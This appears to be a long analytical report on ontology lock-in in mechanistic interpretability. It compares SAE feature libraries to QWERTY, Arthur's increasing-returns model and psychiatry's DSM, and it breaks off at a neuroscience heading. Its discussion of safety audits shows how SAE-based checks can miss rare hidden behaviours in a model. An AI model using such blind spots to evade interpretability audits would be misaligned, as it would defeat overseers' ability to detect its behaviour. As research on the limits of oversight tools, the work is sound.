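# Ontology lock-in in interpretability: whether shared feature libraries and tools make it costly to change the units of analysis

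## What a feature is, and what it would mean to be locked into features

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network by splitting it into parts and working out what each part does. Researchers choose the kind of part first, and every later label, diagram or safety finding depends on that choice. Since 2023 they have usually chosen "features", which they extract with a tool called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and several groups have built public libraries, software and benchmarks around features. A field's ontology here is the set of kinds of part that its researchers treat as real and use to describe their findings. Ontology lock-in would mean that researchers keep using features because of these shared resources, even after a better kind of part has become available.

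### Neurons, directions and superposition

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Its internal state at any point along the way is a list of numbers called an activation. A list of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on a plane, and the same geometry holds for a list of several thousand, although nobody can picture a space with that many dimensions.

Interpreting a language model's activations one number at a time mostly fails, even though in many layers each number is the output of one artificial neuron. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a small language model in which a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Knowing that this one is active reveals very little about what the model is processing.

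The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues worked out on very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). On this account, a feature is a property of the input, such as being in French, that the network represents as a direction in the space of activations. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. If the network represents more than n features, some directions must overlap, and a reading along one of them picks up a little of the features it overlaps with, an effect called interference. Interference does limited harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together.

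Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it represented more than two and let them overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that can be checked by hand, in which three features are represented by arrows of length 1 on a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the readings along the three arrows are 1, −½ and −½. Setting the negative readings to zero, as an ordinary network layer can, recovers the original values exactly. If all three features are equally active, the arrows cancel, and no method can distinguish that state from one in which no feature is active.

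It is less clear how much of a real language model works like this. Lewis Smith (2024) writes in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* that the evidence supports a weak form of the claim that features are directions well, but he calls a strong form much more speculative. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the weak form as the claim that some concepts are represented as directions, and the strong form as the claim that all are. It also cites work showing that the strong form is false for some models.

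### The sparse autoencoder

Suppose a network does store its features as overlapping directions. Nobody hands the researcher a list of them. An SAE is a small second network that researchers train on a large sample of activations in the hope of recovering that list. Its first equation writes an activation x as a weighted sum of vectors from a learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a direction of length 1, each f is the strength of that direction in x and is never negative, and b is a constant offset. An encoder computes the f's from x with one matrix multiplication, an added constant and a step that sets negative results to zero. The second equation is the loss, the quantity that training pushes down. Writing x̂ for the sum above, it is

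loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most of the f's to zero, and λ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for sparsity. Each d must have length 1. Without this rule, training could double every d and halve every f, which would halve the penalty without changing the sum. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes this loophole. Some newer designs drop the penalty. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the k largest f's on each input and sets the rest to zero.

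The researcher chooses λ (or k) and m, the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 entries for one layer of 512 neurons. So the number of parts in the finished explanation depends partly on the researcher's choices.

An entry in the dictionary is called a latent, and this report distinguishes latents from features. In *‘Feature’ is overloaded terminology* (2024), Smith, writing for Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, complained that the literature used "feature" for a property of the input, for the network's representation of that property, and for an entry in an SAE's dictionary. He wanted a separate word for the dictionary entry. A network may have a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and a given SAE may or may not have a latent that recovers it. Using the same word for both assumes that the SAE has recovered the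 network's feature.

Labels put in one more step. Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the common procedure: collect the texts on which a latent is active, then ask a language model what they have in common. The result is a summary of examples, and it can be a fair summary even if the latent matches nothing that the network uses. (Hussein and colleagues, incidentally, apply the word "latent" to the whole list of f's, so the vocabulary has not fully settled.)

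### One activation, two decompositions

Take an activation with just two numbers, x = (7, 4), and a dictionary of three directions, each of length 1:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.6, 0.8)

With no offset, the activation is

7d₁ + 4d₂ = (7, 0) + (0, 4) = (7, 4)

and it is also

4d₁ + 5d₃ = (4, 0) + (3, 4) = (7, 4).

Both sums are exact, and both use two of the three latents. Suppose d₁ is labeled "blue", d₂ "square", and d₃ "blue square". The numbers 7 and 4 don't determine whether the network has represented something strongly blue that is also square, as in the first sum, or a blue square plus some extra blue, as in the second.

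Both sums have zero reconstruction error, but the penalty is 11λ for the first and 9λ for the second, so an SAE trained with the loss above should end up with the second. A TopK SAE with k = 2 has no such penalty, so its loss doesn't favor either sum. Either way, the choice comes from the training rule, and it is correct only if the network builds its activations the way the rule rewards.

More data may not reveal the true feature directions. If every activation in the sample lies between the directions d₁ and d₃, a dictionary containing only d₁ and d₂ reconstructs all of them perfectly, and so does one containing only d₁ and d₃. More data does help when features are rare enough that most activations contain only one, because the activations then cluster along the true directions.

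Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) give a general condition for avoiding such ties in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*. It uses the "spark" of a dictionary, which is the size of the smallest set of its vectors that is linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others. If the spark is greater than 2k, no activation has two different exact descriptions with k or fewer active latents. The spark in our example is 3, because any three vectors on a plane are dependent and no two of ours are. That guarantees a unique description with one active latent (3 is more than 2) but not with two (3 is less than 4), which is why the tie was possible.

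The condition is of little help with real dictionaries. Computing the spark is intractable at scale, and *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states that it is poorly understood whether SAEs learn dictionaries that give a unique answer. The guarantee also assumes exact reconstruction, and large SAEs fall far short of that. Sharkey and colleagues report that inserting a 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4 reduced its text prediction to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), no general theorem yet establishes that the recovered features are a model's unique and complete ontology.

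Leask and colleagues give a larger version of the same problem, in which a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, with two active on any input. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, with only one active. The sparsity penalty favours the nine, even though the network uses six. The field had hoped to find what Leask and colleagues call canonical units, parts that are unique, complete and impossible to split further. Experiments since 2024 suggest that SAE latents are not canonical units.

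### Why the division matters

Even if two decompositions both reproduce the activation, it matters which is right once somebody relies on an explanation for inputs they haven't checked it on.

The Alignment Forum post *Or, partly against discussion about generic “features” in mechanistic interpretability* describes a network that sorts pictures of blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes. One can describe its middle layer with two directions, for redness and cubeness, or with four, one per type of object. Both descriptions fit all four types, but they differ on a purple cube if the network really computes with colour and shape. The two-direction description then predicts an in-between colour and a full cube shape, while the four-direction description gives no prediction or a bad one. The post grants that an account built on features the network does not use will probably generalize differently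 from the network. It still defends the four-way description for some purposes, because if the network behaves alike within each type, a tester has four cases to check instead of every possible picture. That seems right, and it means that a unit of analysis can be useful even when it is wrong about the mechanism.

A safety audit needs more than that. An auditor checking a model for hidden behaviour might list the latents that are active on the relevant inputs, read their labels, find nothing alarming, and report that the model has no such behaviour. This works only if the behaviour has a latent, and the most commonly quoted score for an SAE, the share of variance it explains, doesn't reveal when that latent is missing.

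Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAEs recover the true features of synthetic data. They generated activations of 100 numbers each from 3,200 known features, some common and many rare, with about 20 active at a time. Four leading SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common features, so they could miss a hidden behaviour, which is likely to be rare. Because the data were synthetic, with feature directions drawn at random, the percentages may not carry over to a real language model. Even so, the gap between variance explained and features recovered is a serious problem for anyone who treats explained variance as a measure of completeness.

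Some omissions are visible. Researchers who draw diagrams of how latents influence one another add "error nodes" for whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. Shi and colleagues report that in Anthropic's 2025 work on an 18-layer model, paths through error nodes carried 39% of the weighted influence from input to output, even with a dictionary of 10 million latents. Dividing a network into the wrong units is harder to notice because there may be no error to display, just as both ways of writing (7, 4) were exact. Shi and colleagues therefore separate the claim that the model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces its activation from the claim that the explanation predicts what happens under changes it was never fitted to. The second claim is much harder to establish.

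### What would count as lock-in

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues offered three working definitions of a feature, said which one they had in mind, and added that it was probably important not to commit to a definition prematurely. The worry about lock-in is that the field has committed to one anyway, more because its tools rely on it than because of arguments for it.

That equipment comes in three layers. The first is the trained dictionaries and their labels. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, holds more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, and according to Shi and colleagues, it took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Neuronpedia, a public website, shows a page of example texts for individual latents. These dictionaries, labels and pages are specific to their latents, so a different unit would need new ones. The second layer is software. TransformerLens, a widely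 used library, lets a researcher read or change activations at named places in a model, called hook points, while other libraries train the SAEs. Code like TransformerLens depends little on the unit, since a researcher can split an activation in any way after reading it. The third layer is benchmarks. SAEBench, the main one, scores dictionaries on a fixed set of tests, and so influences what counts as progress. If its tests presuppose a dictionary of latents, it may be impossible to score a different kind of unit on them.

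Critics of the standard units also use the shared tools. Leask and colleagues argued against canonical units using two Gemma Scope dictionaries, TransformerLens and Neuronpedia's pages. Korznikov and colleagues trained their SAEs with a shared open-source library and ran part of their evaluation on SAEBench. The simpler reading is that shared tools made this criticism easier, though their use could also be a sign of how hard it is to argue outside the standard units. The tools have not stopped people from testing the unit, but replacing it is harder because the existing dictionaries, which tests can reuse, mostly can't be reused for a new unit.

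So researchers' continued use of SAE latents is weak evidence of lock-in. They may use latents because they work well enough. Shi and colleagues, who document many of their failures, still find them useful for detecting concepts and intervening on models in particular settings. Or researchers may use them because switching would mean training new dictionaries, labelling everything again, rewriting code and losing comparison with earlier results. Downloads and citations would look the same in either case. Lock-in, as economists have used the word since the 1980s, requires both the second situation and a better alternative. Leask and colleagues were unsure whether canonical units exist at all. If nothing better is available, the field's problem is a lack of options, which calls for a different remedy. To show lock-in, one would have to identify a unit that does better on work people care about,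 and then find researchers who know of it but keep using latents because of what they would have to redo or lose by switching.

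## How an early lead becomes lock-in: the theory since the 1980s

Lock-in became famous among economists through the example of the typewriter keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David asked why the top row of letters on a personal computer still spelled QWERTYUIOP when nothing in the engineering of computers required it.

David's story begins with Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The metal bars that carried the letters, called typebars, jammed when a typist struck them in quick succession, so Sholes spent years rearranging an alphabetical keyboard to reduce jams. Remington, the arms maker, took over production in 1873 and finished the layout. Few people bought the machine, and according to David, the United States had not much more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. By then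 inventors had already designed typewriters without typebars. Some later ones used a layout called the Ideal, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

David argues that QWERTY won because of touch typing, which arrived late in the 1880s and used Remington's keyboard from the start. A typewriter was worth more to an office if typists knew its layout, and a typist's training was worth more if offices owned matching machines. David calls this technical interrelatedness. He also points to economies of scale, since the whole system became cheaper to use as more people joined it, and to "quasi-irreversibility", since it was expensive to retrain a typist who had memorized one layout. Manufacturers could rearrange keys cheaply, so they adapted the machines to the typists. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of typewriters without typebars began to offer QWERTY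 too, even though their machines had no typebars to jam.

David also made the stronger claim that the industry had standardized on "the wrong system". He relied on U.S. Navy experiments from the 1940s with a rival layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey had patented in 1932. According to the Navy's figures, the gain in efficiency paid for a typist's retraining within ten days of full-time work. David thought employers still had little reason to pay for retraining, because a retrained typist could take the skill to another firm.

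### Arthur's model with numbers

David drew on a model by the economist W. Brian Arthur, who circulated it as *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published it as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). The model rests on increasing returns, meaning that each adoption of a technology makes the next more rewarding. Returns can increase because users learn to improve the technology, as engineers did with supersonic aircraft after flying some. They can also increase because compatibility is valuable. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of track gauge: a railway benefits more from using a gauge when more of its connecting lines use it too.

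Suppose two standards, A and B, compete for users. Half the users initially prefer A and half prefer B. They arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks whichever standard is worth more to them at that moment. Each earlier adopter of a standard adds 0.5 to its value.

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| A-leaning user | 10 + 0.5 × (adopters of A) | 8 + 0.5 × (adopters of B) |
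| B-leaning user | 8 + 0.5 × (adopters of A) | 10 + 0.5 × (adopters of B) |

At first everyone follows their own taste. A B-leaning user gives up 2 by choosing A, and each adopter in A's lead makes up 0.5 of that, so the user chooses A only when it leads by more than 4. The general rule in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* is that the lead must exceed the difference in taste divided by the benefit per adopter. Once A leads by 5, B-leaning users choose A as well, every later arrival adds to the lead, and B never gains another user. Likewise, a lead of 5 for B shuts out A.

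The order in which people arrive can therefore decide the outcome, even when the people and their tastes stay the same. Suppose five people lean toward standard A and five toward standard B. If the A-leaning five come first, A leads 5 to 0, the other five follow them, and A ends with all ten; the reverse happens if the B-leaning five come first. If the two groups alternate, each standard gets five.

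An outside observer who knows every payoff still can't predict the winner from an even start. Each arrival is equally likely to move the lead by one towards A or towards B, until one of them leads by 5. If users whose payoffs are tied follow their own taste, the chance that A wins from a lead of x is (x + 5)/10. One early adopter raises A's chance from 50% to 60%, and a lead of three raises it to 80%. Arthur uses the term "historical small events" for the unmodeled circumstances that determine the order in which users arrive. These events matter much less without increasing returns. If the 0.5 were zero, everyone would always follow their own taste and the market shares would drift towards one half.

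Suppose B now improves by 3 for everyone, so that its basic value is 11 to A-leaning users and 13 to B-leaning users. Both kinds would now prefer B if the number of users didn't matter. But a B-leaning newcomer gives up only 5 by choosing A, and a lead of more than 10 outweighs that, so every newcomer still picks A once its lead is that large. An improvement that comes when A leads by 8 therefore reopens the contest and gives B a 30% chance of taking the market, while the same improvement has no effect on the outcome if A already leads by 12.

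In Arthur's model, adopters choose once and never switch. To see why existing users stay even when they can switch, suppose each gets a payoff of 0.5 for every other current user of the same option. Suppose also that 41 people use A and nobody uses B. Of the 41, 21 lean toward A and 20 lean toward B.

| | Stays on A with everyone | Moves to B alone | Moves to B with everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-leaning user | 30 | 11 | 31 |
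| B-leaning user | 28 | 13 | 33 |

All 41 would be better off if they moved together, but each would lose at least 15 by moving alone, so they all stay, even without any confusion or irrationality.

Paying users 10 to switch has no effect, because even the B-leaning ones need more than 15. If the payment is 16, B-leaning users start to switch, and each switch reduces the amount the next user needs by 1. After sixteen switches, the remaining B-leaning users switch without payment, and the A-leaning users follow. Arthur likewise concluded that a modest government subsidy won't revive an excluded technology, and that a large one will drive out the dominant technology instead of balancing the two.

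Two qualifications in the 1983 paper matter for science. First, lock-in happens only if the benefits of adoption keep growing for long enough. If the gain of 0.5 per adopter stopped after three adopters, A would never be worth more than 9.5 to a B-leaning user, who would stay with B at 10 or more, and both standards would survive. Second, lock-in doesn't need an accident at the start. In the case Arthur considered most common in practice, people adopt a technology for sound reasons, conditions change, and by then their habits and other equipment depend on it. His examples were the programming language FORTRAN and the narrow gauge of British railways.

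### Was QWERTY really a mistake?

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, a commentary on Arthur's 1989 paper, Page credits Arthur with changing the old rule that markets choose the best technology into one that holds only under certain conditions. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis became the best-known critics of this conclusion, starting with the keyboard. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) reported finding virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout.

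The Navy experiments are weak evidence. MIT's *The Dvorak Keyboard*, which otherwise explains the layout's advantages, says they were biased at best and fabricated at worst, and Dvorak himself apparently helped oversee them. In the mid-1950s the U.S. General Services Administration commissioned a properly controlled study from Earle Strong. An article reposted at Yarchive says that study ended any serious effort to change keyboards, and that later ergonomic research also found little advantage in Dvorak's layout. The dispute isn't quite settled, since Dvorak's supporters accuse Liebowitz and Margolis of leaving out relevant facts about Strong, according to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*.

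One of David's own examples also raises a difficulty for his account. The Apple IIc computer had a built-in switch that turned its QWERTY keyboard into a Dvorak one, and he doubted that many people would use it. But with that switch, a person typing at home needed neither a new machine nor an employer's cooperation. If ten days of practice repaid the effort, it is hard to see what held such people back, so either relearning takes more effort than the Navy reported or the gain is smaller.

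Liebowitz and Margolis then turned to the theory. Their *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) separates three degrees of path dependence, which they thought other economists had run together:

- First degree: an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Someone who parts their hair on the left one morning may do so for life, and lose nothing by it.
- Second degree: the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known this when they made it. People regret the outcome, and it is costly to change, but it was a reasonable decision on the information they had.
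- Third degree: a better option was known and attainable, and people did not take it. Only here is there an avoidable error.

Evidence for the mild versions is easy to find, and Liebowitz and Margolis complain that it makes the strong one seem plausible. The later debate partly supports them. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, used probability theory and simple search experiments to argue that particular historical circumstances shaped QWERTY. That is good evidence of path dependence, but it doesn't show that typists would be better off with another layout.

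On this scheme, the comparison includes switching costs. The 41 users of A would gain 121 in total by moving to B together (21 people gain 1 each and 20 gain 5 each). If relearning costs each of them 2, the total cost is 82 and the move is worth making, although the A-leaning users would need compensation. If relearning costs 4 each, the total is 164 and they should stay with A. Switching costs keep people on A in both cases, and an outsider would see a whole population using the standard it likes less, but staying is a mistake only when relearning costs 2.

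Liebowitz and Margolis argue that even an avoidable error occurs only under special conditions. They examine another of Arthur's examples, in which the first adopter would get 10 from A and 4 from B, but B's payoff rises faster, so B is better for everyone once more than 30 people use it. Arthur argues that the first adopter takes A, and so does everyone after. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that adopters who know these payoffs and expect a large market would choose B from the beginning. If adopters don't know, somebody who does could profit by buying up B and paying the early users to join. Liebowitz and Margolis illustrate this by recasting A and B as two towns competing for firms. If 100 firms will eventually come, a landowner who owns all of town A could profitably spend up to 1,450 on attracting them, and one who owns all of town B could spend up to 2,090, so the better town should win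 the bidding.

This argument is strong where somebody can own the standard, but weaker in science, because nobody can charge later users for the benefit of a better unit of analysis. Researchers do earn credit for introducing one, and a rich laboratory may pay for the early work anyway.

Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, showed that firms with identical preferences and complete information don't get trapped in an inferior standard. If they decide in turn, the last firm will switch if all the others have, the firm before it can count on that, and so on back to the first. When firms are unsure what the others want, this reasoning fails and all of them may wait, which Farrell and Saloner call "excess inertia". In *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), they added that when a transition has to be gradual, the first to switch bear a disproportionate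 share of the temporary cost of incompatibility. They also found that a change can go ahead too readily because those who switch ignore the users they leave stranded on the old standard, which they call "excess momentum".

In actual markets, the technology with an early lead has sometimes lost. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* lists the VHS video recorder next to QWERTY as an inferior technology that locked in. Liebowitz and Margolis give a different history. Sony launched its Betamax recorder in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS used a larger cassette, which held more tape. When RCA began selling VHS machines in the summer of 1977, they could record for four hours against Betamax's two, and VHS was outselling Betamax within months. Buyers wanted to record a whole film or football game, and VHS was better at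 that. In Arthur's model, Betamax's lead was still too small to outweigh VHS's longer recording time.

Laboratory evidence supports the same conclusion. In 2009, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran experimental markets to see how often participants would stay with an inferior product. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), they found no cases and concluded that the danger of lock-in existed mostly in the minds of theorists. That seems too strong, since an experiment can't easily reproduce the years of training and the equipment to which David attributed much of the cost of switching. Still, the results put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a particular field or market has locked in.

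### Dependence and bandwagons in science

In Arthur's model, lock-in depends on the number of users. The philosopher William Wimsatt's idea of generative entrenchment concerns how much else depends on a thing, so it can apply even to a single laboratory working alone. Keestra (2020), in *Anchoring Innovation with Generative Entrenchments*, explains that as more downstream features of an evolving system come to depend on an element, the element becomes more stable and changing it becomes more disruptive. For example, a mutation in a gene that lays out an animal's body plan affects everything that later development builds on that plan, so such genes change slowly. Wimsatt (2006), in *Generative entrenchment and an evolutionary developmental biology for culture*, extended the idea to culture, where people acquire skills in sequence and later skills depend on earlier ones.

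The work needed to change something grows quickly with the number of things built on it. Suppose a research group defines a unit of measurement, builds ten procedures on it, and obtains five results with each procedure. Correcting one result means redoing only that result, changing a procedure means redoing six things (the procedure and its five results), and changing the unit means redoing 61 (the unit, the ten procedures and all 50 results). This is true even if nobody outside the group uses the unit, and whether the unit is good or bad.

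Entrenchment also has benefits. According to slides by the Insite Project (2014), an entrenched part makes evolution more conservative at that point but can also support a burst of new forms that depend on it. Scientists couldn't build much on a unit that they redefined every year. We can therefore use entrenchment to judge how hard a unit would be to change, but not whether it should be changed.

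The sociologist Joan Fujimura studied how a scientific approach first attracts users. Her *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988) examines the rise of research on oncogenes, which are genes that can help turn a normal cell into a cancerous one. Fujimura found that laboratories adopted the oncogene theory as part of a "standardized package" with recombinant DNA techniques, which let biologists cut, join and copy pieces of DNA. The theory gave a laboratory a question to work on, and the techniques gave it a routine way to start. Because the package moved easily between laboratories and lines of research, people with different interests could use it and connect their work, and oncogene research grew rapidly into a bandwagon.

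This is close to David's technical interrelatedness, with a theory and a set of techniques in place of a keyboard and a typist's training. But Fujimura presents the bandwagon as one way scientific concepts change. A package that makes one approach easy to join can draw researchers away from an older one, and a later package could draw them away in turn. Rapid uptake of a theory and its tools therefore doesn't by itself show lock-in, which depends on whether a rival could offer an equally convenient package and what laboratories would have to abandon to adopt it.

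### Four tests for lock-in

The claim that a field is locked into its units of analysis raises four questions. The first two concern path dependence. Lock-in also requires that the answers to the last two be yes.

1. Did adoption raise the reward for further adoption? A large number of users doesn't settle this. The evidence has to show that newcomers gained from the presence of earlier users, for instance through shared training or compatible equipment, and that the gain was large next to the differences in merit. QWERTY passes, because typists and offices each gained from the other's choice.

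2. Was the early choice contingent? In other words, could small events have led people to choose something else? For QWERTY this is likely, given how few machines Remington had sold by 1880 and how many rival designs followed. A no here doesn't rule out lock-in, as FORTRAN shows, but it means that people had good reasons for the original choice.

3. Was a better alternative available? It must have existed in usable form when people could have switched, and it must have been better at work they cared about. The case against QWERTY is weakest at this point, because the evidence for Dvorak's superiority is so poor.

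4. Did people pass over the alternative because of switching costs, and not on its merits? The best witnesses are people with little to lose by switching, such as a beginner who types alone on a computer that offers both layouts. If such people choose the alternative while experienced users who admire it stay put, switching costs are the likely reason. If the beginners don't want it either, the alternative probably isn't much better.

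## Four sciences and their classifications: what was entrenched and what was revised

Scientists who measure only what the standard categories call for may never collect the evidence against those categories. Typists don't have this problem, because they can use QWERTY and still find out that another layout is faster. Researchers in psychiatry, neuroscience, molecular biology and astronomy all adopted a standard set of units, built other work on it, and later found that it was wrong or incomplete. Revising it was much harder in some of these fields than in others.

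### Psychiatry: agreement before validity

The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), published by the American Psychiatric Association, lists the symptoms that count towards each psychiatric diagnosis. The first edition, published in 1952, was meant for collecting statistics, according to Tabb's *Psychiatric Progress and the Assumption of Diagnostic Discrimination* (2015). The third edition, DSM-III (1980), gave each disorder an explicit checklist so that two clinicians who saw the same patient would reach the same diagnosis. Psychiatrists call this agreement reliability. A diagnosis is valid if it picks out a real condition that its patients share. A diagnosis can be reliable without being valid, just as two doctors can agree that a patient has a fever without knowing which illness is causing it.

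Steven Hyman, who directed the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) from 1996 to 2001, became a leading critic of the result. In *The diagnosis of mental disorders* (2010), he explained that new treatments had made agreement between clinicians urgent by the mid-twentieth century, when researchers understood too little about mental disorders to define them correctly.

The psychiatrists whose work led to DSM-III expected its diagnoses to prove valid eventually. Hyman, in *Psychiatric diagnosis* (2015), traces the plan to Eli Robins and Samuel Guze, who proposed in 1970 to start from symptoms that cluster together. They expected each cluster to run in families, stay stable over a patient's life and eventually have a laboratory test. Hyman thinks this was reasonable at the time, but the evidence contradicted it. Patients often move from one diagnosis to another, and a family may include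 one person with schizophrenia, another with bipolar disorder and a third with no diagnosis but some cognitive impairment. Genetic studies estimate the overlap in common variants between schizophrenia and bipolar disorder at about 70%. Researchers also found no natural gap between ill and healthy people in the symptoms of depression or autism.

The checklists also give the same diagnosis to people with very different symptoms. Major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms for two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest, which allows 227 combinations. Two patients can each have five symptoms and share only one. For post-traumatic stress disorder, Tabb cites a count of 636,120 qualifying combinations.

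The checklists also separate people who probably belong together. DSM-5, the 2013 edition, requires six months of illness for a diagnosis of schizophrenia, so people who have had similar symptoms for less time fall into another category, schizophreniform disorder. Hyman complains that the DSM's writers invented this category as filler and then treated it as a disorder in its own right.

By then a great deal depended on the categories. Many funders and journal editors required DSM diagnoses, or similar ones from the World Health Organization, because they believed this made studies comparable. Clinicians learned the categories in training and needed them for administrative purposes. Kendler, who had chaired the scientific review committee for DSM-5, adds in *DSM Issues* (2014) that structured interviews, treatment guidelines and population surveys all used them. US regulators approve drugs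 for particular DSM diagnoses, and insurers base their decisions on those approvals. The psychiatrist John Miller argues in Psychiatric Times' *Is a New DSM Necessary, and How Should It Look?* that patients can therefore have trouble getting treatment when a definition changes.

Hyman's main argument is that this arrangement reproduced itself. A funder asks for a DSM diagnosis, so a researcher recruits only people who meet its checklist. The results then describe only the groups the checklist defines. When a committee later revises the manual, it has plenty of evidence for adjusting the existing checklists but very little for dividing patients differently. Kendler, who is much less hostile to the DSM, asks how anyone could improve the criteria using data sets that record little besides the criteria.

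Kendler also describes a "box canyon problem". Psychiatrists can improve criteria that are roughly right through a series of small, tested changes, but no such series will fix criteria that are deeply wrong. He still opposes letting a committee think up a replacement, and wants the supporters of a rival scheme to show first that it works better. This rule is sensible, but it favours the existing scheme, because a rival starts without the decades of data that researchers have collected under the DSM.

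### What happened when a funder changed its rules

In April 2013, a few weeks before DSM-5 came out, Hyman's successor at NIMH announced that the institute would move its research away from DSM categories. In *Transforming Diagnosis*, Insel (2013) complained that researchers had been rejecting biological markers for not matching a DSM diagnosis. He compared this to dismissing electrocardiograms because many patients with chest pain have normal ones. Under the new policy, a trial could recruit everyone who came to a mood clinic, whether or not they met the criteria for major depression.

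NIMH's alternative was the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), a grid with psychological functions, such as responses to threat or reward, along one side and levels of measurement, from genes to behaviour, along the other. Insel described it as a framework for collecting the data that a future classification would need, and said it wasn't a clinical tool. Two weeks later, he and the American Psychiatric Association's president-elect warned in a joint statement that the effort would take years to fulfil its promise (quoted in Dx Revision Watch, *NIMH Director issues joint statement with APA President-elect on DSM's validity*, 2013).

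Research has since shifted somewhat toward studying several diagnoses together. *Research Domain Criteria in NIMH Grants Characterized Using Large Language Models* (Perlis, 2025) used a language model to classify the abstracts of 8,897 NIMH grants first funded between 2003 and 2023, worth $17.7 billion in 2023 dollars. About 20% of the grants were for research across several diagnoses, and that share rose by an average of 1.1 percentage points a year. If the rise was steady, the share grew from roughly 10% to 30% over the period.

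Perlis concludes that NIMH's emphasis on RDoC had its intended effect, but the evidence that this emphasis caused the trend is much weaker than the evidence for the trend itself. The average includes several years before RDoC existed, the study has no comparison with other funders, and Perlis could see only successful applications. The benefits are also unclear. Grants that crossed diagnoses led to about 2.4 more publications than other grants after statistical adjustment, but their odds of leading to a patent were 63% lower, and neither figure measures whether patients are better off.

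Clinical practice has changed much less. In *New diagnosis in psychiatry*, McGorry, Hickie and colleagues (2025) report that RDoC does not directly guide it. They also review the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP), which replaces yes-or-no diagnoses with more than 100 graded dimensions. They find that HiTOP has shown better reliability and predictive power than traditional classifications, but conclude that none of the alternatives they examined is yet fit for purpose. Bruce Cuthbert, a co-author, helped develop RDoC, so the conclusion does not come only from RDoC's critics.

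Psychiatry therefore gives a split result on the four tests for lock-in. Shared diagnoses made further use more rewarding, and Hyman describes the decisions behind DSM-III as historically contingent. But everyday clinical work fails the third test because nobody has a complete replacement ready. The case for lock-in is stronger in research, where recruiting patients in some other way doesn't require a new manual, but funders discouraged doing so for decades.

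Tabb's account of the harm explains why the research case differs. According to Tabb, researchers assumed that DSM checklists sort patients into groups about which they can discover useful biological facts. She calls this the assumption of diagnostic discrimination and thinks it did more damage than DSM-III's choice to put reliability ahead of validity, which critics often blame. Researchers can make this assumption just by using a checklist to choose whom to study, even if they believe the diagnoses are invalid and are trying to replace them. On this view, RDoC helps because it lets researchers choose their own groups. For example, a team interested in fear circuits can study anyone who seeks help for anxiety.

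One objection to RDoC is that it merely swaps one set of assumptions for another, because every study has to group people somehow. Tabb accepts that researchers need categories, but replies that RDoC's designers made theirs broad and open to revision. She warns that these categories could become entrenched, as the DSM's did, unless NIMH keeps revising them. Interpretability researchers who doubt that SAE latents are the right units face a similar risk if they still use latents to decide which network behaviours to examine.

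The American Psychiatric Association is now trying to make the DSM easier to revise. According to KIOS's *It's the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis* (2026), it has revised the manual about every 15 years and wants the next one to be a "living document" online. The association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) also proposes recording biological factors, living conditions and symptoms that cut across diagnoses. Psychiatric Times' *Future DSM Plans Overlook Core Problem of Validity* (2026) objects that these plans leave the main question, validity, unanswered. Online publication will make the text easier to change, but a new definition will still affect drug approvals and insurance.

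The comparison with interpretability is weakest for psychiatry. Changing psychiatric categories can affect patients' insurance coverage and prescriptions, while retraining an SAE dictionary does not. But in both fields, shared categories can shape the samples that researchers collect.

### Neuroscience: one cell at a time

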